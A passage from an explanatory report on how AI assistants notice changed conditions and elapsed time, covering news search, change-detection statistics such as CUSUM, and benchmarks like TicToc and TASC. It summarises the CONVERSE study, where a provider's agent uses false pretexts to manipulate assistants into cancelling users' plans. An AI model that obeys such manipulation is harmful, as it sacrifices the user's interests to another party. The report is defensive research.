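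For recent news, however, searching helps a lot. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 on questions drawn from each day's BBC reports. The best four scored above 90%, and turning search off lowered the chatbots' scores by 31 to 46%. The questions were multiple choice, and scores were about 16 to 17% lower on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. Over 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or none. When a chatbot found the right page, it almost always answered correctly.

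### Why an unprecedented event is the hardest case

A model whose training data includes nothing like an event in the news will tend to rate a true report of it as improbable. Some skepticism is justified because most sensational claims are false, but the model then needs too much evidence to accept the report.

Suppose a model puts the odds of a sudden nationwide closure of restaurants at 1 to 100,000. It then reads a report that is 1,000 times likelier to appear if the closure is real than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by that ratio, or 1 to 100, so the report is still probably false. Two more reports of the same quality, if they are independent, would bring the odds to 10,000 to 1 in favor of the closure. The model can therefore correct a low initial estimate quickly, but only if it searches for the other reports.

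Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the company's system had flagged the Maduro question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, something about the wording or context led the system to use less computation on the question, so the answer may have come from stale data. Nobody outside the company knows what triggered the flag. If it was the strangeness of the claim, the system put less effort into checking the kind of claim that most needed it.

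Accurate knowledge can make a model more likely to reject newer facts. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the system prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Without that line, the model would deny it, because its training ended too early and had taught it to reject a similar claim, Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which has a later cutoff. Developers can add such a line for a change they know about, but not for an event that hasn't happened yet, such as a new pandemic.

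The chatbots in the Maduro case received a question that named the event, whereas Alice's assistant receives only an instruction to book dinner, which contains nothing unusual to check.

### False reports that things have changed

An assistant that believes every report of change will cancel plans that are still good. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a BBC journalist published a blog post of invented facts, and ChatGPT and Google's AI tools soon repeated them as true. Search had found a recent page on the subject, but the page was false.

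True and false material also arrive together. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that after Maduro's capture, fake photographs of him in custody circulated although officials had released none. A system would have been wrong to conclude from the fakes that the whole story was a hoax, or to treat them as confirmation.

The wording of a question can also mislead a model. When Suzgun and colleagues added small false premises to their news questions, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. The model that was best at spotting false premises ranked only second in accuracy, which suggests that the two skills are partly separate. An assistant should therefore word its searches neutrally, for example by asking "What are the current rules for restaurants in this city?" rather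 than "Why did the city close its restaurants?"

Some false claims come from parties with something to gain. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested assistants that plan travel, home purchases and insurance by talking to a service provider's AI agent. In some tests, the provider's agent uses a plausible pretext to try to get the assistant to cancel the user's existing plans, including calendar appointments. With GPT-5, attacks of this general kind succeeded in 58% of travel tests and 82% of insurance tests. Across all the benchmark's security attacks, about 11% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 60% against GPT-5. The users and their data were synthetic, and the assistants had no trusted source for checking the agent's claims. A pandemic would give a dishonest agent a convincing pretext for a cancellation, but a real assistant can have a trusted source to check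 it against.

### A procedure for looking things up

In principle, a lookup is worthwhile when *p* × *L* exceeds *c*, where *p* is the chance that the fact has changed, *L* is the loss from acting on the old fact, and *c* is the cost of looking. If a lookup costs two cents and a wasted booking costs $50, the assistant should search whenever *p* is above 1 in 2,500. But a model that puts the chance of a nationwide closure at 1 in 100,000 would skip the search, and in the first week of a pandemic that estimate is far too low. For actions that spend money, send someone somewhere or undo an existing plan, the developer should require a lookup however confident the model is.

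The table gives a starting point. Its time limits are judgments, and no study has tested the procedure as a whole.

| Planned action | What to check | Where to look first | Oldest acceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book or keep a meal, class or event | Whether it is open or going ahead; local rules and health advice | The venue or organizer; the local authority | Same day |
| Book or start a trip | Whether the service is running; entry rules; warnings | The carrier; the governments concerned | Same day, and again before departure |
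| Remind the user to go somewhere | Whether the place is open | The venue | Same day as the reminder |
| Cancel a plan because of a reported change | Whether the report is true | The authority responsible, or two independent reports | A few hours |
| Draft a message or save a note | Usually nothing | None | None |

The program that runs the assistant should enforce these rules, because instructions only partly change how often a model searches. The booking tool could reject any request that doesn't come with a recent lookup. This needn't take many lookups, since one check each morning of the rules and warnings for Alice's city could cover every booking, reminder and trip that day. The program should also add the date and place to the query, since models are more likely to search when a question includes a time. This would plausibly help with standing instructions too, though that is untested.

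The best source for a fact is whoever controls it. A restaurant can confirm whether it will open on Friday, and a health authority can confirm what it advises. News organizations are useful when officials are slow, though ten articles based on one agency report count as a single source. The assistant should check what a booking service's agent tells it, and treat a social media post as at most a reason to search. Alice is the authority on what she wants, but if she mentions a lockdown, the assistant should look it up before acting on it or contradicting her.

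The search should also use the local language. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots were least accurate on Hindi questions, at 79%, compared with 89 to 91% for the other regions. On those questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A closure order may appear first, or only, on a city's own website.

The assistant should measure a result's age from when the information was last updated, and shouldn't treat an undated page as current. When sources conflict, it should first check whether they describe the same day and place, then prefer the source with authority over the fact. If that doesn't settle the conflict, the assistant should record it as unresolved, avoid any step it can't undo, and tell the user what it found.

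A failed search needs similar care, because a timeout or an empty results page isn't evidence that nothing has changed. If the deadline allows, the assistant can try a second source or wait. If it still can't find out, it should say that it has no current information, as Anthropic instructs Claude to do. It helps Alice to hear "I couldn't check whether restaurants are open," while telling her that they are open could repeat the Maduro mistake.

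On Monday, Alice's assistant tries to reserve a table for Friday, and the booking tool prompts it to do a lookup. The assistant searches for the city's current rules on restaurants, the health authority's advice and the restaurant's own notices. Suppose it finds that restaurants may open, that the authority has advised people since Sunday to avoid crowded indoor places, and that the restaurant's website lists its usual Friday hours on a page last updated a year ago. That page is too old to rely on, so the assistant has to contact the restaurant.

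The rules cover whether Alice is allowed to go, and the advice covers whether going is wise, so they don't conflict. If the restaurant confirms that it will open, the assistant can book the table, but it has reason to doubt that Alice still wants it, and it can't look up how cautious she and Bob are.

If the search had failed on Monday, the assistant could have tried again on Tuesday, since it usually reserves only a few days ahead. If an outside agent had claimed that every restaurant in the city was closed and offered to cancel the dinner, the city's website would have shown that the claim was false. Even if Monday's search shows that restaurants are open, the assistant needs to check again before Alice leaves home on Friday, because a government can close them in between.

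## Detecting a change in conditions from incoming data

The lookups described so far check facts that a developer has listed in advance, such as whether a restaurant is open. The company that runs an assistant for many users (the provider) can also watch its own records for signs of a change that nobody thought to look up. When conditions change, people cancel more bookings, restaurants close or stop answering, and users correct suggestions they used to accept. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes reducing each interaction with a deployed model to a score, such as whether the user corrected the model, and testing whether the scores have shifted from their usual pattern. The assistant's uncertainty could be another score.

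The statistical methods for detecting a change in conditions are much older than language models. They come largely from factories, where inspectors needed to notice quickly when a machine started making bad parts.

### Outliers, drift and abrupt changes

One cancelled dinner gives the provider very little evidence that conditions have changed, since Bob may just have a cold. Machine-learning researchers use the term concept drift for a change in the pattern a model has learned, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) excludes one-off outliers and noise from the definition.

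In an abrupt change, all new data suddenly follow a different pattern. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of consumer behavior in the COVID-19 pandemic. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns alternate while the new one becomes more common, as when Alice and Bob cook at home occasionally at first and later most of the time. Incremental drift passes through intermediate stages, such as dinners that start a few minutes earlier each month. A pattern can also return after an absence, as restaurant meals did after the lockdowns.

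Outliers, gradual drifts and abrupt lasting changes are hard to tell apart at the start. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) points out that the first cases of a gradual drift look like random noise. Similarly, the first cancellation caused by a pandemic looks like one caused by Bob's cold. Only more data can separate them, so every method of detection involves some waiting. The distinction matters because the provider should ignore an outlier, follow a gradual drift with small, regular updates, and stop relying on much of its older data after an abrupt lasting change.

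### The cumulative sum test

One of the oldest methods, the Shewhart control chart, signals when a single observation or batch is unusual enough. It suits bookings badly because a single booking has only two outcomes, so a chart that checks one booking at a time must signal at every cancellation or never. Larger batches avoid this, but the provider must then wait for each batch to fill, and the chart doesn't use data from earlier batches.

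In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which adds up the evidence from successive observations. Suppose that people normally cancel 5% of bookings and that they cancel 30% when conditions have changed. The evidence from each booking is its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much likelier the outcome is at the new rate than at the old one:

- A cancelled booking adds ln(0.30 / 0.05) = ln 6 = 1.79.
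- A kept booking adds ln(0.70 / 0.95) = −0.31, so it subtracts 0.31.

Likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add. In ordinary conditions, the average booking contributes 0.05 × 1.79 − 0.95 × 0.31, or about −0.20, so the sum drifts down. After the change, it contributes 0.30 × 1.79 − 0.70 × 0.31, or about 0.32, so the sum starts to rise.

A plain running sum would react far too slowly. After a year of ordinary conditions, with two bookings a week, it would stand at about −21, and after a change it would need some nine months to climb back and reach +4. What matters is how far the sum has risen above its lowest point so far. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, shows that this is the same as never letting the sum fall below zero:

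new sum = max(0, old sum + log-likelihood ratio of the latest booking)

The test signals a change when the sum reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 4, a short run of bookings might go as follows, with sums calculated before rounding.

| Booking | Outcome | Contribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept | −0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | Cancelled | +1.79 | 1.79 |
| 3 | Cancelled | +1.79 | 3.58 |
| 4 | Kept | −0.31 | 3.28 |
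| 5 | Cancelled | +1.79 | 5.07 (signal) |

Three cancellations in five bookings is more than one would expect even at the new rate, so this signal comes early. After the change, the sum gains 0.32 per booking on average, so it needs about 12 bookings (4 / 0.32) to reach the threshold. That takes six weeks for a user with two bookings a week. Alice books dinner with Bob only once every two weeks, so the signal would take about 24 weeks. Even if every dinner were cancelled, the signal would come at the third cancellation, four weeks after the first.

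Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, review proofs that, for a given rate of false alarms, essentially this test has the shortest possible average delay in detecting a change in the worst case. The proofs assume that observations are independent and that the rates before and after the change are known.

A provider can estimate the old rate from its records, but it has to guess the new one. The test above was built for a rise to 30%, and its sum climbs on average only if the true rate exceeds about 15%. If cancellations doubled from 5% to 10%, the sum would still tend to fall, and the provider could miss the change for a very long time. One remedy is to test many possible new rates at once and use whichever fits the data best. This takes more computing because the provider generally can't update the result from a single running total.

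### False alarms against detection delay

A false alarm is a signal that conditions have changed when they have not, and the detection delay is the time between a change and the signal. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. An exact calculation gives these averages for the booking example.

| Threshold | Bookings between false alarms | For a user with two a week | Bookings to detect the change | For a user with two a week |
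|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 11 months | 7 | 3½ weeks |
| 4 | 600 | nearly 6 years | 12 | 6 weeks |
| 6 | 4,600 | 44 years | 18 | 9 weeks |

Each step up in the threshold adds five or six bookings to the delay but multiplies the time between false alarms by six or more, so the added delay is fairly small for the protection it gives. *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) restates a general rule that a threshold of ln γ gives an average of at least γ observations between false alarms. For a threshold of 4, that minimum is only 55 bookings, so a provider that sets its threshold by the rule will usually get fewer false alarms than it planned for.

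These figures apply only if bookings are independent and the ordinary cancellation rate stays constant. But cancellations bunch together during snowstorms and train strikes, and they vary with the season. The provider should compare each day with the norm for that weekday and time of year, and check the threshold against past records.

The right threshold also depends on what a signal triggers. If it only prompts a few extra searches, a false alarm costs a few cents, and a threshold of 2 may be fine. If it makes the assistant stop booking restaurants across a city, the provider should use a higher threshold. The provider can also use both, with the lower threshold triggering searches and the higher one bringing in a staff member.

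### Pooling data from many users

Six weeks is too slow for a pandemic, but a provider can detect the change faster by pooling bookings from many users. A thousand users with two bookings a week produce about 12 bookings an hour, so the same test would detect the change in about an hour. It would also give a false alarm every 600 bookings, or every two days. To keep false alarms to one a year, the provider needs at least 104,000 bookings between them, and the general rule gives a threshold of ln 104,000, or 11.6. The sum then takes about 36 bookings, or three hours, to reach the threshold.

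This assumes that the change affects everyone. If only a tenth of the users live in the affected city, the overall cancellation rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, and the pooled sum keeps falling. A separate test for the 100 users in that city, again with one false alarm a year, would need about 29 bookings, or one day, to detect the change. Providers should pool data by place as well as across all users. Xie, Zou and their co-authors also describe rules that raise an alarm only after several local sums have crossed their thresholds, which helps when someone may have tampered with one of the data streams.

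On the Monday of the outbreak, Alice's own record shows a year of dinners that went ahead, with no sign that conditions have changed. If other people in her city started cancelling on Saturday, pooled data could give the provider a signal before her assistant tries to reserve the table.

Detection puts privacy at risk because the provider has to use records of when people went out and when they changed their minds. Even the timing of an alarm can reveal something about the person whose cancellation set it off. Xie and Zhang reduce this risk by adding random noise to both the sum and the threshold. Their method satisfies differential privacy, which here means that changing any one observation alters the probability of an alarm at a given moment by at most a factor of *e*^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

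In the booking example, the noise adds little to the delay in the long run if ε is at least 4.2, but an ε that high gives weak privacy protection. With ε = 1 and one false alarm a year, their formula gives a threshold of about 100 instead of 11.6. The thousand users' bookings would then take about 26 hours to reach it, compared with three hours without the noise. The guarantee applies to each booking separately, so someone who makes a hundred a year has less protection overall.

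The provider still holds the original records under this method. Users' phones could instead add noise before sending anything, but the delay then grows faster as privacy is strengthened. *Locally private online change point detection* (2021) finds, for a more general regression problem, that the delay grows with the inverse square of the privacy parameter, so halving that parameter roughly quadruples the delay.

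### Estimating when the last change happened

The cumulative sum test gives an alarm but not a probability that conditions have changed, and it requires the user to guess the new rate. The algorithm in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) avoids both limitations. It keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. With each new observation, the run length either grows by one or resets to zero.

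For each possible run length, the algorithm first calculates the probability of the new observation using only the data from that run. It multiplies this by the run length's previous probability and then splits the result. A share *H* goes to the possibility that a change has just happened, and the rest goes to the run continuing. *H* is the hazard rate, the assumed chance of a change at each step. Finally, the algorithm rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

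Suppose that 5% of bookings are normally cancelled, that this rate changes once in 250 bookings on average, and that after a change any rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Three bookings in a row are then cancelled. The chance of this is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, at the old rate. At an unknown new rate it is 1 in 4, which is 2,000 times as high. The cancellations therefore raise the odds that a change came just before the first of them, compared with no change at all, from about 1:250 to about 8:1. The full algorithm also considers every other possible date for the change.

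The result depends on the assumed hazard rate. If the provider assumed one change in 5,000 bookings, the odds of a change after the same three cancellations would be only 2 to 5. A fourth cancellation would raise them to more than 6 to 1.

The method also makes predictions by averaging the forecasts from all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities, so older data lose influence as a recent change becomes more likely. On measurements from the drilling of a well, Adams and MacKay found that the estimated run length dropped to zero at the visible jumps between rock layers, and that the forecasts became less certain just afterwards, when there was little new data. An assistant should become less certain in the same way in the first week of a pandemic.

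However, they did not measure false alarms or delays. A single extreme value can also be mistaken for the start of a new run. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends the approach to allow for such values.

### Monitoring text and language models

Much of what an assistant receives is text, which is harder to monitor than a count of cancellations because the provider has to decide what to measure. A narrow measure may miss an unexpected change, while a broad one reacts slowly. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the monitor revise its measure as data arrive.

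The monitor detects change by placing bets. Before each new text, it uses the earlier ones to bet on what has changed, for example that more messages now mention illness. It then compares the new text with a calibration set, a sample of texts from before any change. The bet wins if the new text shows more of the suspected feature than the sample average, and the monitor signals a change when its total winnings pass a threshold. Because it bets before seeing each text, its bets have no expected gain when nothing has changed, however often it revises them. This guarantee strictly holds only as the calibration set grows very large, but 30 texts were enough to control false alarms in the experiments.

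In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. The practical monitor that detected the change fastest used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, which soon included whether the review mentioned ambiance. A fixed monitor that already had sample text about ambiance was slower, which suggests that even a correct guess about the change can be hard to turn into a good measure.

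They also tested an AI scribe's drafts of clinical notes, and doctors' edits to them, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. A monitor based on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text, detected the change faster than the question-based monitor, probably because the update had changed the notes in many ways at once. Hospital staff still found the questions more useful because they showed what had changed. In both tests the researchers knew there was a change to find, and they warn that a language model may identify something that merely accompanies the real cause.

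Prompts can vary more with who the users are than with when they write. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared English prompts sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. On a similarity measure where values near 0 mean a large difference, prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and prompts from different regions averaged 0.05. An influx of users from a new region could therefore be mistaken for a change in the world.

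They also fine-tuned small models on one set of prompts and compared them with models trained on prompts from the new setting. A judge model preferred the better-matched model in 73% of comparisons on average. This shows that such shifts can matter, but the models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how much a leading assistant's performance would drop.

Other researchers apply the cumulative sum test to the AI system itself. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses it to catch agents that are failing during a task, and *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses it to find the point where a model's output starts to include made-up content. These monitors might not flag Alice's assistant for booking the usual table in a pandemic, because the assistant would be working normally.

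A provider can also mistake a change in its own system for a change in the world. Xie points out that a shift in the scores can come from a new model version, a search tool or a refusal policy as well as from users. If corrections rise only among users who received last night's update, the provider should suspect the update first.

### What a signal can miss

Cancellation data often arrive after the first harm. The sum rises when people cancel plans they have already made, and some people will have gone out before it is high enough to signal a change. If Alice goes to dinner and catches the virus, the provider still records a kept booking, which lowers the sum by 0.31 and so counts as evidence that conditions have not changed.

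The variable that matters may also be missing from the data. Contaminated tap water in a restaurant district would not affect cancellations until people heard about it. Adding variables helps, but each one brings false alarms, and no provider can list everything that might go wrong.

In 2008, Google researchers noticed that searches about flu tracked the spread of the disease, and they built a model to predict outbreaks from those searches. By 2013 the model was overestimating flu by a factor of two, and Google dropped it in 2015. CSET notes that the exact causes are unknown but that user behavior had shifted, partly because Google had changed its product. An assistant's provider can also change the behavior it monitors by changing its product. If the assistant starts asking before it books, people will make fewer unwanted bookings, and cancellations will fall even though conditions are no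 safer.

A statistical change also does not show which actions have become unsafe. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) describes "virtual" drift, which alters the data without making a model's decisions worse but can still trigger false alarms and unnecessary adaptation. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic text, argues that a detectable shift need not mean a loss of safety, and it combines general drift signals with measures of harm. For example, restaurant cancellations would rise if a popular booking site stopped charging for them, but eating out would be as safe as before. In a pandemic, the same rise could mean that eating indoors is dangerous while ordering a takeaway is fine.

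A signal therefore justifies looking for a cause, but not cancelling anything. The provider can respond by requiring a fresh lookup for every booking in the affected city, including those an earlier search cleared. If the lookups show health advice against crowded rooms, the assistant has a reason that applies to only some actions. If they show only a new cancellation policy, the provider can update the normal rate and continue as before.

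### How much history to discard

Once a change is confirmed, the provider has to decide which old data still apply. The change dates roughly from just after the cumulative sum was last at zero. In the worked example, this is after the first booking, which leaves four bookings from the new period.

Those four bookings are a poor guide to the new cancellation rate. Three were cancelled, which suggests a rate of 75%, but the true rate is 30%. The test stops when cancellations happen to bunch together, so the data just before a signal tend to exaggerate the change. The provider should treat the first estimate as very uncertain and revise it as more bookings come in.

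A fixed window, like the ten days that Instacart used, is simple but keeps too much history just after a change and too little in calm periods. Another option is to give each new booking a fixed weight, so that older ones gradually count for less. If the true rate rises from 5% to 30%, a weight of 10% moves the estimate about 72% of the way in 12 bookings, but it also makes the estimate vary more in ordinary weeks. The run-length method of Adams and MacKay adjusts automatically, using a long history until a change becomes likely.

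The provider should decide separately for each thing it estimates which history to discard, since a new cancellation rate doesn't change what Alice likes to eat. Xie adds that guarantees about a model's accuracy may also lapse when conditions change, and that the provider may have to suspend them until it can rebuild them from new data. Meanwhile, the provider can switch to a simpler fallback, send decisions to a person or turn off the affected feature.

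The provider should still keep the old data. The pre-pandemic pattern may return, and without that data the provider would have to relearn it from scratch.

### Detecting the return to normal

An assistant can also keep precautions in place for too long. If it still avoids restaurants a year after the danger has passed, it is again acting on an out-of-date assumption.

In principle, the provider can run the test in reverse, with 30% as the current rate and 5% as the one to detect. A kept booking then adds 0.31 and a cancellation subtracts 1.79. Once conditions are back to normal, the sum gains only 0.20 per booking on average, so reaching a threshold of 4 takes about 20 bookings, or ten weeks for a user with two a week. Detecting the end takes longer than detecting the start because most people keep their bookings even at the higher rate, which makes a kept booking weak evidence. Pooling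 shortens this delay as well.

The reverse test can give a signal even if the old conditions haven't returned. If cancellations settled at 10%, the sum would still climb, but more slowly, and the test would eventually signal a return to 5%. The provider should measure the new rate before it restores the old settings. It may also want a higher threshold for lifting precautions than for starting them, because a quiet month can come between two waves of infection.

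The larger problem is that precautions cut off the data. If the assistant stops booking restaurants, there are no bookings to keep or cancel, so the sum doesn't change. The people who still go out are probably the least worried, so their low cancellation rate would make conditions look safer than they are. The provider needs evidence that doesn't depend on its own bookings, such as official notices, restaurants' opening hours and reservations that users themselves request.

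Each precaution should also have a review date from the start. On that date, Alice's assistant can recheck the city's rules and the health authority's advice, even if no new data have come in. If the authority has withdrawn its advice and other people are keeping their dinner plans, the assistant can start suggesting restaurants again, though Alice may want to wait longer than most people in the city.

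## Noticing that the date of a stored plan has passed

The methods so far check for changes in the world, but an assistant can also make the simpler mistake of assuming that no time has passed since the last message. A language model receives a conversation as text, so unless the program around it adds the time, a reply that Alice sends after ten seconds looks the same as one she sends after ten weeks. If her last message was about dinner on Friday, the model may still try to help her prepare for that dinner when she writes again months later.

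Earlier chatbots had this problem too. *Mind the Gap Between Conversations for Improved Long-Term Dialogue Generation* (2023) describes chatbots that received the time between conversations, and human judges found that these chatbots chose more relevant topics. Ignoring the gap can do more harm in an assistant than in a chatbot that merely sounds odd, because the assistant can send someone to an appointment that was last month.

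### When people would check again

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants recheck information when a person would. Its dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, such as hotel bookings, train delays and airline baggage rules. In each conversation, the assistant has already used a tool to look something up or carry out a task, and the user then asks a question that depends on the result. The assistant can answer from the earlier result or call the tool again.

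Each conversation comes in three versions that differ only in the gap before the last question. The gaps are shorter for subjects that change quickly. They average three seconds, three minutes and three hours for stock market orders, and three minutes, three days and three months for baggage rules.

At least five people judged whether the assistant should check again in each version. Of the 5,592 versions, the researchers kept the 3,016 on which the judges clearly leaned one way. People wanted a new check in 1,112 of these and a direct answer in 1,904, so an assistant that never checked would match them 63% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers average the success rates for the two groups:

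score = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

When people wanted a check, TP counts the cases where the model made one and FN the cases where it didn't. When people wanted a direct answer, TN counts the cases where the model didn't check and FP the cases where it did. A model that never checks gets 0% on the first group and 100% on the second, for a score of 50%, the same as random guessing. A model that checks in 70% of the cases where people wanted it to and 45% of the cases where they didn't scores (70 + 55) / 2, or 62.5%.

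None of the 18 models scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. Without timestamps, the best score was just over 55%. Timestamps made most models check more often, both when people wanted a check and when they didn't, so the models made little use of the times themselves. They also checked more often in longer conversations, even when the time gap was about the same. If Alice's assistant followed this pattern, it might be less likely to check after a ten-week silence in a short conversation than after five minutes in a long one.

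A general reminder about elapsed time in the prompt had almost no effect. Detailed instructions, with examples of when to check after different gaps, substantially improved the scores of advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini but did little for most others. Further training worked better. Cheng and colleagues trained five models on 50 of the scenarios using direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor one response over another. All five scored much higher on the other 26 scenarios. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how much a leading model would gain.

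TicToc leaves out the cases where people were unsure, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. It also mostly concerns information that may or may not have changed, whereas an assistant can work out for certain whether the date of a dinner or medical appointment has passed.

### Appointments that are already over

Assistants can get this wrong even after checking the date. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations that a user resumes after a long break. In one, a user has a health check booked for 6 May. The assistant's notes from 1 March list how to prepare, along with the user's plan to rest that night and try again the next day. The user returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The notes don't show whether the health check took place.

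The researchers collected 940 responses from five models in such conversations, varying the date of the user's return and how the model learned the time. Four of the models answered direct questions about dates almost perfectly. When the user's message left out the date, these four called a clock tool 93% of the time.

Even when the model had checked the clock, 42 of 92 answers given after the appointment date wrongly treated the appointment as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in its reasoning that 6 May was a month ago, but then told the user to write down the appointment details, go to bed early and try again tomorrow.

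The researchers could compare a model's written reasoning with its answer in 346 cases. In 116 of them, the reasoning said that the appointment's date had passed, but the answer prepared the user for it anyway. The reasoning also noted the date in all 226 cases where the answer did not treat the appointment as upcoming. A developer therefore can't assume that the answer will be right just because the reasoning correctly notes the date.

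Su and colleagues then gave the models more help. The table compares each kind against a baseline in which the model was left to check the clock itself.

| What the model received | Matched pairs | Treated as upcoming without help | Treated as upcoming with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current date, in the user's message | 118 | 71 | 28 |
| A clock reading, inserted before the answer | 124 | 73 | 32 |
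| Both dates and a statement that the appointment's date had passed | 123 | 73 | 0 |

The models needed different amounts of help. One, qwen3-vl-plus, never checked the clock once the date had passed, and giving it a clock reading corrected all 25 of its errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually did check but didn't apply what it read, and inserting a reading only reduced its errors from 21 to 19. It stopped making them when it was given the result of comparing the reading with the plan's date. A newer version, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made no such errors in 21 answers, even without help.

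When models were told that the date had passed, 102 of 189 responses used wording that suggested the event had taken place, although the models had no evidence that it had. This count is rough because it comes from a keyword search, which also picks up hedged mentions.

Su and colleagues propose three causes for the original error. First, a model connects words like "tonight" and "tomorrow" in an old note with the day of the new message, so a plan made in March to "try again tomorrow" becomes a plan for 6 June. Second, models tuned to be helpful tend to offer something concrete, and the old checklist is the most concrete thing in memory. Third, a model may call the clock as a routine step and then write its answer from the earlier conversation without using the result.

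The study doesn't establish which of these is right. The researchers support the first by noting that errors with an inserted clock reading rose from 18 of 93 after a 30-day gap to 30 of 93 after 120 days. But "tonight" is just as wrong after 30 days as after 120, so it isn't clear why this cause would produce the increase. A more direct test would be to replace the relative words in the notes with dates and see whether the errors disappear.

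The researchers wrote all the conversations themselves, in Chinese, and every set of notes included the plan to rest tonight and try again tomorrow, which may have made the mistake more likely. AI judges scored most of the results. When the researchers repeated a sample of 48 test cases, the verdict on whether the answer treated the event as upcoming stayed the same in only 35. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would make this mistake with real users, though these limitations are less likely to explain the large differences between the kinds of help.

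### Results on newer models

*Before You Continue* (2026) reports that 13 models, including several released in the summer of 2026, showed a similar gap between knowing the time and using it. Its benchmark, TASC, uses everyday rules with a time limit. In one example, a patient due for sedation at 11:30 may drink clear fluids until two hours before arrival. At 10:05, the patient asks whether to finish a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, 35 minutes after the patient should have stopped drinking.

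On average, the models caught 30.5% of such violations. Claude Opus 5 caught the most, at 84.9%, followed by Kimi K3 at 47.8%. GPT-5.5 caught 36.6% and GPT-5.6 Terra 30.2%. Opus 5 also gave unnecessary warnings most often, in 7% of the cases where the user was keeping to the rule. When the conversation contained no information about the time, the models asked for it in fewer than 4% of cases.

The models answered 92% of direct questions about elapsed time correctly, so poor arithmetic was not the main problem. In a separate set of 33 scenarios, each model received both a direct question about elapsed time and an ordinary request. In 62.1% of the cases where a model calculated the time correctly, it missed the violation when responding to the ordinary request. Adding the elapsed time to the system prompt corrected 45.8% of all the misses in this set.

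These percentages describe difficult cases, because the researchers chose test items partly for how well the items distinguished between models. The problem persists in recent models, but the percentages don't measure how often users will meet it. Developers can't assume a good model has solved it, since Claude Sonnet 5, from the same company as Opus 5, caught only 38.9%.

Training can also help. *TIME* (Das, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on conversations with timestamps, including messages that contained only the time, to represent silence. The largest model's score on a test of reacting to time rose from 37.4 to 64.8 out of 100, and its reasoning fell from 911 tokens per answer to about 84. Even after training, it failed about a third of the time. Das developed the test alongside the training, so an independent test might show a smaller gain.

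### Comparing the dates in ordinary code

Ordinary code can compare two dates, so a developer doesn't have to wait for better models. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *ChronoState*, which studies a more elaborate method. They fed the elapsed time into a small language model as a number inside the network, where no user or web page could alter it through the text. The model then chose what to do about expired data, finished jobs, missed deadlines and idle sessions.

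The model chose correctly 93% of the time. The same base model reached 99% when the researchers trained it with the elapsed time written in the prompt. Simple rules scored 100% because they defined the correct answers. When the researchers gave the model the wrong time, it usually acted on that time, and accuracy fell to 33%. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple expiry and deadline checks. Code would also go wrong with a bad clock, so the program should take the time from a trusted source and not from the conversation.

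The program should then give the model the conclusion of the comparison, not just the numbers. Writing the elapsed time next to each message improved a few models' TicToc scores by at most about four points, and in TASC it corrected fewer than half of the misses. In both cases, the model still had to work out what the elapsed time meant for the request. Su and colleagues eliminated the error by stating that the date had passed. The tasks and models differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but stating the conclusion takes little extra work. For the patient before sedation, the program would write "The time for drinking ended at 9:30" instead of "It is 10:05."

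It should also put this statement next to the user's new message. In TASC, models caught 36.1% of violations when every message had a timestamp, but 18.6% when the current time appeared only in the system prompt.

The program should convert relative dates to calendar dates when it saves a note. "Dinner on Friday" becomes "dinner on Friday 13 March, 7 pm", with the restaurant's time zone in case Alice is travelling. The program should also store an end time, because at 8 pm the dinner is neither upcoming nor over. A language model may have to extract the date from Alice's message, and it can make mistakes, so the program should keep her original words too. Some plans have no date, such as dinner "when Bob gets back from Spain". The program should label these as undated so that the assistant doesn't treat them as current.

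### Recording the outcome as unknown

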